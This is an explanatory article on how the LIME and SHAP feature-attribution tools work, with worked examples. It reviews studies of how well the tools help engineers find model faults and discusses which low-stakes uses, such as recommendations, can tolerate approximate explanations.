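# When to rely on LIME, SHAP and similar explanation tools: debugging, low-stakes systems and consequential decisions

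## What do LIME and SHAP compute?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining individual outputs of machine-learning models. Each takes one case, such as a patient or a loan applicant, and divides the credit for the model's output among the facts the model received about that case, giving the result as a short list of numbers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

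A trained model is a function that takes in features, the recorded facts about a case, and computes an output, usually a number. Training adjusts the function until its outputs fit the answers in past cases. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, for example, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1,189 records from five hospital systems. Each record has 11 features, including age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and the output is the probability that the patient has coronary artery disease.

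Some models need no separate explanation. A short decision tree or a regression with a few terms is an interpretable model, meaning it is simple or structured enough that people can follow how it reaches each output. The heart-disease model is a random forest, which combines more decision trees than anyone can hold in mind at once. It is a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) point out in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that an engineer can sometimes read every line of code and check every coefficient of a large neural network and still not understand how it produced a particular prediction.

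Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. To explain a complex model, they use a simpler model that approximates it. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model's output that a separate procedure produces after training. LIME and SHAP both produce local explanations, which concern one output rather than the model's overall behaviour. Both use feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in that output.

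### How LIME works

LIME studies the black box from outside. It needs only the ability to submit inputs and read the outputs that come back.

LIME first needs a set of features that a person can understand, which may differ from the features the model uses. For text, each feature is the presence or absence of a word. For an image, it is the presence or absence of a patch of similar pixels. For a table of numbers, LIME by default divides each column's range into four bins, so that an explanation can refer to "cholesterol in the top quarter" instead of cholesterol in general. LIME then follows four steps.

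1. Perturb the input. LIME makes thousands of altered copies of the case by deleting random words, greying out random patches or drawing new values for the columns of a table.
2. Query the model. It runs the black box on every copy and records the outputs.
3. Weight the samples by closeness. Copies that resemble the original case count for more, and copies that differ from it count for less.
4. Fit a sparse linear model. LIME looks for a weighted sum of a few features that best reproduces the recorded outputs. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

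Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one minimisation:

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, f is the black box, and g is a candidate explanation from a family G of simple models. L is the local error. To compute it, LIME squares the difference between the outputs of f and g for each altered copy, multiplies it by πₓ, the copy's closeness to x, and adds up the results. Ω is a penalty for complexity. In the original paper, it is zero if g uses at most K features and infinite otherwise, so g can never use more than K. Without the penalty, the best-fitting g might use hundreds of features, too many for a person to follow.

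The user has to choose how to sample the copies, how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance from the original (the kernel width), and how many features to keep, because the mathematics does not determine these choices. For tables, the LIME software defaults to 5,000 samples, at most ten features, and a kernel width of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

Those defaults make the neighbourhood wide. Garreau and von Luxburg describe how, for each feature in a table, default LIME picks one of the four bins with equal probability and then draws a value from within that bin. The copies therefore come from across the whole range of the data, and only the weights make the explanation local. The weight of a copy is exp(−m/2ν²), where m is the number of features that landed in a different bin from the original and ν is the kernel width. With the default width, a copy that shares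 no bin with the original still gets a weight of about 0.41, against 1 for a copy that shares every bin, regardless of the number of columns. A narrower kernel makes the explanation more local but leaves fewer effective samples.

Garreau and von Luxburg also proved that, in the default version of LIME, the coefficients are proportional to the true ones if the black box is linear, and that a feature the black box ignores gets a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise. But they found that a coefficient can also vanish at particular kernel widths. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged two limits of LIME. The features used in the explanation may be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of image patches can express that. And if the black box is highly nonlinear even close to the case being explained, no linear explanation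 will fit it well.

### The Shapley value

SHAP borrows its arithmetic from a problem in game theory, how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the people who produced it. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. Suppose the profit is known for every possible group of employees. An employee's Shapley value is then the average amount by which profit rises when that employee joins a group, taken over all the groups the employee could join:

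φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

The sum runs over every group S without employee i, including the empty group. The number of employees is n, |S| is the size of the group, and v(S) is the profit that the group makes alone. The bracket on the right is therefore the profit that i adds by joining S. The fraction on the left weights that amount. If the employees arrive one at a time in random order, the fraction is the chance that exactly the members of S are already there when i arrives. So the Shapley value is the average profit that i adds, taken over all possible orders of arrival.

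SHAP treats a model's features as the employees and its output as the profit. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once the user has fixed what a missing feature means, only one way of splitting an output into a sum of shares has all three of these properties: the shares add up to the output (local accuracy), a missing feature gets nothing (missingness), and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three, which was much of the argument for SHAP.

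### Background data and the missing feature

The analogy fits v(S) poorly because an employee can stay at home, but most models cannot run with half their inputs blank. SHAP therefore simulates a feature's absence with background data, a set of reference examples with which it compares the case. To compute v(S), it keeps the features in S at their values in the case, fills in the remaining features from a background example, and runs the model on the combined input. It repeats this for every background example and averages the outputs. This is called the interventional value function. The SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 random background examples for tree models.

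The meaning of SHAP values depends on the background data. Chen and colleagues give the example of an older man's predicted risk of death. If the background contains only older men, the values explain why his risk differs from that of his peers. If it is drawn from everybody, they explain why his risk differs from that of people in general. A poorly chosen background can produce meaningless attributions. In another example from Chen and colleagues, the background for a linear model is a row of zeros. A man's sex receives an attribution of 0 if the data codes "male" as 0, but −10 if it codes "male" as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

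Lundberg and Lee originally defined SHAP with a conditional average, which fills in missing features only with values that are plausible given the ones already fixed. They then used the interventional average as a convenient approximation. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argued that SHAP should be defined with the interventional average instead. Their example is a model that outputs its first feature and ignores its second, in data where the two features are always equal and each is 1 half the time. For a case where both are 1, the conditional version gives each feature 0.25, even though the model never uses the second. The interventional version gives the first feature 0.5 and the second 0.

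That seems decisive for an engineer who wants to know which inputs the model uses. Chen and colleagues are less willing to choose one version, with good reason. Someone looking for hidden reliance on a protected characteristic, such as sex, may want the credit to spread to correlated features. Another drawback of the interventional version is that its hybrids can be people who could not exist, such as someone with one person's weight and another's body mass index. The rest of this discussion uses the interventional version unless stated otherwise.

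### A worked example

Suppose a model has two yes/no features, which are independent in the background data and each "yes" half the time. The model outputs 1 if both are "yes" and 0 otherwise. The case to explain is (yes, yes), where the output is 1.

| Features held at the case's values | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.25 |
| the first only | 0.5 |
| the second only | 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

If the first feature is added first, it raises the average output from 0.25 to 0.5, a contribution of 0.25. If it is added after the second, it raises the average from 0.5 to 1, a contribution of 0.5. The two orders are equally likely, so its Shapley value is the mean of the two contributions, 0.375. The second feature has the same value by symmetry, and the two values sum to 0.75, the difference between the output of 1 and the average of 0.25.

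The equal split matches intuition fairly well. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, showed 34 people a similar model, in which fever and cough together raise a risk score from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most popular answer was 30 each.

If the background data in the example contained only people whose first feature is "yes", the average output would be 0.5. The first feature's attribution would drop to 0 and the second feature would get the whole remaining 0.5, even though the model and the case are the same. With the original background data, the output for the case (yes, no) is 0, and the first feature gets +0.125 and the second −0.375. The first feature's number is positive even though that feature makes no difference to this person's output, which is 0 whenever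 the second feature is "no".

For the original case, LIME's linear fit instead assigns each "yes" a coefficient of about 0.61 at the default kernel width. The coefficient falls to 0.5 with a very wide kernel and approaches 1 with a very narrow one. The LIME and SHAP results are compatible because they measure different things. LIME's coefficient estimates how much the output changes, near this case, when a feature switches from "no" to "yes", while SHAP's value is the feature's share of the difference between this case's output and the average output. A reader who sees only "0.61" or "0.375" beside a feature's name cannot tell which of these it is.

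### Exact values, KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Each extra feature doubles the number of groups to evaluate, from four with two features to more than a billion with 30. Calculating exact values directly from the formula is therefore impractical for most models, so the software uses one of two workarounds.

KernelSHAP works for any model. It samples groups of features, evaluates the model on them, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients estimate the Shapley values. The regression is nearly the same as LIME's, but Lundberg and Lee replaced LIME's closeness weights with weights that depend only on the size of the group, and proved that with those weights the regression recovers Shapley values. By default the software samples 2,048 groups plus two for each feature. Because the sampling is random, a second run can give somewhat different values. More samples reduce this variation but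 take longer.

TreeSHAP works only for decision trees and for models that add up many of them. A tree has a limited number of paths from root to leaf, so TreeSHAP can track what share of all possible groups of features would flow down each path instead of trying the groups one by one. Lundberg, Erion and Lee reported that it explained a prediction from 1,000 trees over 100 features in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP's values also do not vary from run to run. In the follow-up *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) estimated that sampling methods would have needed almost two days of processor time to produce comparably stable values for a kidney-disease dataset.

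Interventional TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values, but only for the background examples the user supplies. It removes sampling noise, but the values still depend on the choice of background. If the user supplies no background data, the current software automatically uses a path-dependent version, which fills in missing features based on the number of training cases that went down each branch. Chen and colleagues classify that version as a biased estimate of the conditional values. Two teams can therefore both report "TreeSHAP values" for the same model and mean different quantities.

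The scale of the output can differ too. For a yes/no classifier built with XGBoost, a popular tree package, the default SHAP values add up to log-odds rather than a probability. A value of 0.4 raises the log-odds by 0.4, and the resulting change in percentage points depends on the starting probability.

### What the numbers describe

In a medical example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average predicted risk is 10%, one patient's is 15%, and SHAP divides the difference into +2 points for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for current medication. These figures describe the model, relative to the background data. They do not show that high blood pressure caused roughly a quarter of this patient's risk (4 points of the 15), or that treating it would lower the risk by four points. Blood pressure might be a proxy for something that nobody recorded.

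The word "interventional" is easy to misread. SHAP intervenes only on the model's input, overwriting one number and leaving the others alone, whereas a change in a person's weight also changes their blood pressure and much else. Janzing and colleagues state explicitly that they mean only the causal relation between a system's inputs and its output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, add that attributions are evidence about causes in the world only under assumptions that users rarely state and that rarely hold.

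Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes. Ribeiro and colleagues asked for local fidelity, a match near the case being explained, because a simple explanation can seldom match a complex model everywhere. LIME reports local fidelity as the share of the variation in the weighted outputs that the linear fit reproduces. In the two-feature example, that share is about 76% at the default width, and the fit gives 0.85 for the case itself, where the model outputs 1.

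When SHAP values are calculated exactly, they and the average output always add up to the model's output for the input being explained. The match is guaranteed only at that point, so the values may not describe the model well elsewhere. In the example, the average plus one feature's value is 0.625, but the model's average output with that feature fixed is 0.5. SHAP splits the interaction between the two features evenly between them, so readers can't tell from the two values that the model needs both features at once.

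Research on these tools also covers other post-hoc methods. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) discusses several of them alongside SHAP. A gradient map shows how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input, usually each pixel of an image. An anchor is an if-then rule that covers the case being explained, and the model gives the same output for nearly all inputs that meet the rule's conditions. A counterfactual explanation is a version of the case, ideally changed as little as possible, that would have received a different output.

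How much fidelity is enough depends on what someone does with the explanation. Günther and colleagues accept that an uninformative explanation may be no great problem in debugging or exploratory analysis, but they see a problem in safety-critical and legal settings, where the recipient expects something reliable. An engineer can test an attribution against the model and loses an afternoon if it was misleading. A consequential decision is one that can seriously affect someone's health, liberty, income or rights, and the person affected usually cannot test the explanation. Reversibility, meaning the share of the harm from a wrong decision that someone can later undo, also matters. A bank can reopen a refused loan application, though the house may have gone to another buyer by then, but a hospital cannot reverse an unnecessary amputation.

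## How well do they help engineers find faults in a model?

Approximate explanations suit debugging because engineers can check them. An attribution suggests what the model may be relying on, and an engineer can test this by changing an input, running the model again or retraining it. A fault that the explanation misses can do much more harm than a misleading suggestion, because nothing prompts the engineer to look for it. Experiments on debugging suggest that such misses are the main weakness of these explanations.

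### From an attribution to a confirmed fault

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) imagine an engineer who takes over a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital tag that appears on some of the images. The tag is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. She could establish the fault in five steps, starting from an attribution.

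1. Explain a batch of images that the model labels "arthritis", including some that it gets wrong. In several of them, the attribution puts heavy weight on a corner of the picture instead of the joint.
2. Turn the observation into a claim that could turn out false. If the model relies on the tag, then adding a tag should push the output towards arthritis, and covering one should push it back.
3. Query the model. Paste the tag into untagged images that the model labels healthy, and count how many flip to "arthritis".
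4. Look at the data. Count how often the tag appears in each class, and find out why.
5. Repair and retrain. Crop the tags out of the training images, train again and repeat the third step. Hardly any images should flip now, and the engineer should also check the new model on X-rays from other hospitals.

Adebayo and colleagues define the "spurious score" as the share of images whose predicted diagnosis flips when a tag is pasted in. In their experiments, they treated a model as relying on a signal if the score was above 0.85, and as free of it if the score was below 0.1. The score doesn't depend on the explanation, so if pasted tags change diagnoses, the fault is real even if a poor attribution led the engineer to it. If the diagnoses stay the same, she can drop the idea.

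The score shows only that the model relies on the tag. Someone who knows the subject still has to judge whether that reliance is a fault, and with tables of data this is often the harder part. Suppose a model predicts which patients will return to hospital, and one column holds a code that staff enter only after a patient has returned. The column leaks the answer, and SHAP would probably rank it first. Changing the code and seeing the prediction change would confirm that the model uses it, but the same would be true of any useful feature. Asking when staff enter the code would reveal the leak. The engineer should then remove the column, retrain the model and discard the old accuracy figure, because the leak inflated it.

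### Asking the model directly

Once an engineer has named a suspect feature, she can do without the attribution. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, recommend putting the question to the model by brute force. For a single feature, their procedure works like this:

1. Decide how far the feature may move (δ) and how large a change in the output would matter (ε).
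2. Draw n random values within that range. Put each into the case in turn, leave every other feature alone, and run the model.
3. Conclude that the model is sensitive to the feature if any of the outputs moves by more than ε.

This test never accuses a model wrongly, because a model that ignores the feature gives the same output every time. It can miss a real dependence if all the random values land where the output happens to be flat. In the worst case, the chance of catching a real dependence is

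1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where L is the steepest rate at which the output can change as the feature moves. Take L = 1, an output change of 0.01 and a feature change of 0.05. The term in brackets is then 0.6, and five queries catch a real dependence about 92% of the time. The cost grows exponentially with the number of features that have to move together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%. An engineer seldom knows L for a neural network, which weakens the guarantee. With L = 10, the single-feature test needs about 60 queries instead of five. That is still cheap for most models.

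Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five standard tables, including credit approvals and the origins of wines, and tested whether large attributions identified the features whose changes affected the output most. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every experiment, as expected from a theorem in the same paper. LIME and simple gradients did much better than guessing in some cases and no better in others, and a user cannot know in advance which to expect. On images, every method was comparable to guessing.

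A SHAP value does not measure the effect of a small change in a feature, which makes the SHAP result less surprising. But engineers do read a value near zero as a sign that the model ignores the feature, and the experiments show that this reading is unsafe.

This narrows the use of attribution to suggesting what to query. For a small table, engineers may hardly need the suggestions. The heart-disease model described earlier has 11 features, so an engineer could vary each in turn across all the records, although she would miss features that matter only in combination. But an X-ray can have a million pixels, and nobody can query every possible patch, so a shortlist is useful even if much of it is wrong.

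### Who uses the tools

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019), based on interviews with roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations, found that engineers were the main audience for explanations. Of the eight deployments it lists, five served machine-learning engineers, and the others served loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators. Feature attribution was the most common technique, and Shapley values were its most common form. Engineers mostly used attributions as a sanity check before release. They compared the features that the tool ranked highly with their own expectations or a domain expert's, and investigated any mismatch.

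About twenty of the interviewees were data scientists who did not yet use such tools, and most struggled to work out why a model did badly on certain inputs. Some hoped that explanations would help "narrow down where things are broken". The organisations that did use explanations were mostly members of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that develops good practice for AI, so they were probably keener on explanations than average. One research scientist described strong encouragement from management, but even in these organisations explanation sometimes became a formality.

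Engineers who compare attributions with their expectations will notice only the faults that look odd to them, so they will miss a spurious signal that looks sensible.

More recent interviews in the news industry found much less use of these tools. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product staff at nine news organisations, including the BBC and *Der Spiegel*. Seven of the nine personalise what readers see, but no interviewee explicitly reported using an explanation algorithm for any purpose. Engineers debugged by hand, for example by checking the recommendations for a few users or looking at what similar readers had clicked on. One product manager thought the engineers "probably use everything" but did not know. Another interviewee complained of "so many goose chases" after trying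 a chatbot for debugging.

In fifteen interviews about news recommendation, several interviewees treated explanation as less urgent than other work, such as repairing their data systems. The interviews show that popularity in research papers is a poor guide to daily practice, but they are weak evidence about teams that build credit or medical models.

### The husky in the snow

The best-known evidence that explanations help with debugging comes from the original LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. The classifier got two of the ten wrong, labeling a husky in snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky.

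| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the model | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large effect for such a simple intervention, but the conditions were close to ideal. Snow is easy to see and name, it appeared in the pictures the students examined, and 12 of them had thought of it before they saw any explanation. There was no comparison group that looked at the same pictures a second time without explanations, so some of the improvement may have come from the second look.

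### Four planted bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) ran a broader test. They sorted bugs by whether they enter through the training data, the model's parameters or the inputs the model receives in use. They then planted four bugs in image classifiers and applied a range of attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP. They compared attribution maps using a standard index of visual similarity, on which two identical images score 1 and two random ones score close to 0.

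The first bug was a spurious correlation between background and label. The team pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting model classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, which confirmed that it had learned the backgrounds. All the methods put weight on the background. The similarity between their maps and a relaxed version of the correct answer ranged from 0.78 for KernelSHAP to 0.98 for the best method, with LIME at 0.88.

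Those figures somewhat overstate how well the methods perform. The relaxed answer weights the background by the attribution it receives when no animal is present, so part of the score measures a method's consistency with itself. Against a strict answer, with all the weight on the background, LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, while two gradient-based methods scored below 0.1. The maps would still have been enough to make an engineer suspicious, which is all the loop requires.

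For the second bug, wrong labels, the team flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. For a given image, they compared the map from a model trained on the correct label with the map from a model trained on the wrong one. The similarity ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods. An engineer searching such maps for mislabelled examples would see almost nothing to distinguish them. Adebayo and colleagues report more promising early results from a different kind of tool, which ranks the training examples that most influenced an output.

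For the third bug, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, as a coding error might. Several methods that alter how gradients flow back through the network (LIME and SHAP are not among them) still produced nearly the same maps, although the upper layers no longer contained anything the network had learned.

The fourth bug gave a model the wrong kind of input. The team fed pictures of clothing to models trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, or on general photographs, and generated explanation maps for the results. Some of the maps looked much like those from a model trained on clothing. For LIME and KernelSHAP, visual similarity ranged from 0.38 to 0.72, while the rankings of individual pixels had almost nothing in common. An engineer judging such maps by eye could easily think the model was working normally.

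The study also had 54 participants act as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs, predictions and maps from three gradient-based methods, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend each model for sale. They rejected the model with wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2, but the reasons they gave show that they had noticed the wrong predictions and paid little attention to the maps. They responded the same way to the random weights and the unfamiliar inputs.

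Participants needed the maps only for the model that relied on backgrounds. Most said the maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet the median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model. Noticing something odd was not enough to make them reject it. People know a good deal about dogs, and according to the paper, participants might rely more on the maps in a subject where they cannot judge the predictions themselves.

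### Faults that nobody suspects

In both the husky study and the background test, the researchers knew what they were looking for. In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied what happens when the engineer does not. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs. For each signal, they trained one model that relied on it and compared it with a sound model that did not. They tested four gradient-based attribution methods, a method that measures reliance on concepts chosen by the user, and a method that ranks influential training examples. They did not test LIME or SHAP, so the results apply to those tools only by analogy.

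Attribution works reasonably well when the engineer knows about the tag and runs the method on tagged images. The maps' similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag ranged from 0.65 to 0.81 for the hand X-rays and from 0.47 to 0.76 for the knees. All the methods did much worse with a blurred background, even when the researchers knew it was there.

When the engineer does not know about the tag and happens to explain untagged images, the maps give her no reason to suspect it, because a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. For three of the four attribution methods, the maps from the faulty and sound models differed on such images, with similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, but an engineer in practice has no sound model to compare with.

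What she finds therefore depends largely on which images she explains. If one training image in ten carries the tag, a random sample of 50 will almost certainly include some, and a visible tag may then stand out. If she explains only a few images without the tag, she will learn nothing about it. This is consistent with the paper's advice to confirm a suspicion by explaining images that contain the suspected signal, and by explaining the output class that the signal goes with.

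False alarms were common too. On tagged images, the explanation maps for the sound model, which ignored the tag, still resembled the ideal map for a model that relies on it, with similarities of 0.41 to 0.81. An engineer who trusted these maps would retrain a model that didn't need it. Pasting the tag into a few hundred images would show that it changes almost none of the model's predictions. Such direct tests work very well for ruling out false alarms, but they don't help find faults that nobody suspects.

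The study ended with an experiment on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. Without a warning, participants with any of the three explanation types gave the faulty models a median rating of 3 out of 5, against 4 for people who saw only the predictions. The explanations made them more doubtful, but not enough to reject the models. Among those who were warned, only the people who used the concept method rejected the models, with a median of 2, while those with attribution maps gave a median of 3.

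### Faults in real models

Cases outside these experiments also suggest that the suspicion often came before the explanation. During the pandemic, many groups trained models to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (Su-In Lee is also a co-author of SHAP) showed in 2020 that such models relied on shortcuts. They had good reason to suspect this, because developers had typically collected X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so a model could predict the label from anything that identified the source. The models did far worse on images from other hospitals. Attribution maps then helped to identify the shortcuts, which included the text markers that radiographers place on the film.

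Badgeley and colleagues (2019) found a similar fault with hardly any help from attributions. They tested whether a model that detects hip fractures was using information about patients and hospitals instead of the bone. The model could identify which scanner had taken an image. When they balanced the test cases so that such information no longer predicted a fracture, the model did little better than chance.

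Attribution maps have helped engineers find a fault in at least one well-known case. Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) studied an older image classifier that seemed good at recognising horses. They produced maps for many horse pictures and grouped similar maps together. One group highlighted a line of text naming the source of the photograph, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. To test whether the model relied on this text, the team removed it from a horse picture, which the model then no longer classified as a horse, and pasted it onto a picture of a car, which the model then did classify as a horse. The fault was visible in the maps, and the team found it by examining a great many of them together instead of a few hand-picked ones.

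### What data scientists do with SHAP

Most of this research uses images, but people often use LIME and SHAP on tables. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a table of census records and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000. Five used SHAP, and six used a generalised additive model, an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had planted several common faults in the data, asked questions that led towards each one, and gave participants credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion.

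| Problem | Data scientists who noticed it |
|---|---|
| The data came from 1994 and might not fit the present | 10 of 11 |
| Twenty misclassified cases are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Age replaced with 38, the average, for 10% of high earners | 4 of 11 |
| The same information about education in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours cut into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
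| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |

The age fault is a small leak, because an age of exactly 38 is now a sign of high income. The tools' plots showed it as a visible spike, but several participants explained the spike away. One, using the additive model, said that the plot clearly showed the effect of age 38 and that it "makes sense". A SHAP user ran a quick statistical test, got the same pattern and concluded, "All's good!" The test used the same corrupted data, so it could only reproduce the fault. A better check would have been to run the model on the same people with their ages set to 37, 38 and 39, see the output jump only at 38, and then investigate why the data contained so many 38-year-olds.

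In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, only 5.6% could accurately say what the score in a single-case explanation represented, and more than half did not understand it at all. Some participants saw plots with shuffled feature names, which made the least important features appear to be the most important. They had less confidence in the model than participants who saw the genuine plots, but did not rate it any less ready for deployment. More experienced participants read the plots more accurately and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

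*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people would have done better without the tools, which the survey could not show. In the experiment, 119 practitioners answered five multiple-choice questions about a model and the same census data, again with the planted fault in age. People with ready-made SHAP plots got 42% right and took under five minutes, while people with an ordinary workflow got 59% right and took about 20 minutes. People with plots from an additive model got 44% right, and those with two interactive dashboards got 41% and 42%.

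The comparison is weaker evidence against SHAP than it may seem, because the control group had links and some code for producing their own explanations, and a number of them used these. The experiment therefore compares ready-made plots with analysis that people have to assemble themselves. The control group read documentation, wrote code and thought for longer. In the SHAP group, the plot made many of the wrong answers look obvious. The result still matters, because companies adopt these tools largely to save their engineers time.

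Expertise changes how people use SHAP, but it does not simply make them better at it. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists used SHAP to explore records of *Titanic* passengers. Experts began with the data, formed hypotheses and used SHAP to check them, much as in the recommended loop. Novices started from the SHAP plots and built stories around them. One novice remembered the plots as showing that men were more likely than women to survive, and another read the opposite. Yet novices scored 81% on ten questions at the end and experts 74%, because novices had studied the plots and experts had skimmed them. With only 23 participants, that gap is weak evidence. The questions also tested reading and reasoning about model outputs, and did not measure whether anyone had found a fault.

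### Two models to troubleshoot

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist who argues for interpretable models in high-stakes settings, objects that post-hoc explanation gives engineers two models to troubleshoot instead of one. When an attribution looks wrong, the fault may be in the black-box model or in the explanation.

Some experts in the study by Naqvi and colleagues ran into this problem. They noticed SHAP output that suggested the model had overfitted to a few unusual records, which is a fault in the data or the model. Several blamed SHAP and trusted it less afterwards. Only two realized that the SHAP output was correct.

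Checking the explanation method is also difficult. A common test deletes the features that the method ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a model that looks for security holes in program code. Deleting the top fifth of the words according to two gradient-based methods lowered the model's score by about 72%. Deleting a random fifth lowered it by 88%, so random choice did better on this test than either method.

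He and colleagues propose planting a known fault instead. They train a model in stages to respond to an artificial trigger, and check whether the attribution to the trigger grows as the model comes to depend on it. In one image example, attribution from a simple gradient map had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's growing dependence, compared with 0.61 for LIME. They report that methods which pass such tests are also better at finding spurious signals. A team that repeatedly explains the same kind of model could reasonably run these tests, but they are a lot of work for a single bug. They also support Rudin's point that the explanation method itself needs debugging.

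Her objection matters much less once the engineer has a specific suspicion. The engineer can then test the black box directly by pasting in the tag or changing the age, so the quality of the explanation no longer matters. The objection still applies during the search, when an unfaithful attribution can leave the real fault off the shortlist. It also applies in the many cases where people look at a plot and never run the test.

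An interpretable model would remove the need for a second model to explain it, but it would not make people more careful. Some of the data scientists who explained away the spike at age 38 were using the additive model, whose plots show exactly what it computes. To find faults that nobody suspects, engineers need checks that do not start from an explanation, such as testing the model on data from another hospital or comparing its error rates across scanners, sites and groups of patients.

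## Which low-stakes uses can tolerate an approximate explanation?

An engineer who follows a misleading attribution usually finds out soon, because debugging ends with a test of the model. Other users rarely run such a test, so for them it matters more what happens when the explanation is wrong. A use is low-stakes if it meets four conditions:

- A single error costs little.
- Someone can correct the error quickly.
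- Ordinary use brings errors to light.
- No error deprives anyone of a right.

A song recommendation meets all four conditions, since a listener who dislikes the song skips it, and the skip records the mistake. A wrongly refused disability benefit meets none, because the claimant loses income they had a right to, an appeal can take months, and the agency may never learn of its error if the claimant gives up.

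The third condition is easy to overrate because feedback is often one-sided. An online shop learns that it approved a fraudulent order when the real cardholder complains, but if it blocks an honest customer who then buys elsewhere, it may never learn of the mistake. The conditions also have to be checked for each use of a model, because a shop can use a fraud score to delay an order for headphones while a bank uses the same kind of score to close someone's account.

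### Recommendations and sales tips

Netflix shows some members a short message beside a recommended title, for example comparing a holiday romance with one they have already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-week test on tens of millions of members. Compared with no message, the messages shifted viewing towards titles that were new to the member, and more browsing sessions led to a successful play.

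A language model, not LIME or SHAP, writes the messages for each title, and a separate system picks one to suit each member. The messages can describe a resemblance between two films, but not the computation that put the title on a particular member's screen. That is good enough for choosing a film, because the member can watch ten minutes and decide.

A second language model checks each message and sends failures back for up to three rewrites. Netflix drops any message that still fails. Kong and colleagues reason that sending a bad message damages trust, while sending none only misses an opportunity. A lender can't drop an explanation this way when it owes an applicant reasons for a refusal.

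YouTube Music goes further and has a language model choose artists as well as write the reasons. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Recommendations at Scale*, report that this raised engagement with the app's discovery features by 22%. But the live test introduced the new recommendations and the reasons together, so it can't isolate the effect of the reasons. The model also invented plausible artist names, such as "Gavin DeBardeleben", so the system discards any name it can't match to a database of real artists. Even after the team improved the instructions, an automated rater passed only 74% of sampled recommendation groups, up from 65%.

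Other systems do start from feature attributions. *FIRE* (2025) describes a research system that calculates SHAP values for a recommendation, keeps the largest, and has a language model turn them into a sentence. LinkedIn built a similar tool for its sales staff. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (2023) reports that they often found the feature names in SHAP and LIME lists unintuitive, so the tool fills in written templates instead. *CrystalCandle* (2021) reports that by the end of 2020 its tips had reached more than 5,000 sales representatives responsible for over three million customer accounts. A misleading tip wastes a call, and the customer's answer reveals the mistake. However, the representative gets no such feedback about a promising customer whom the model ranked too low.

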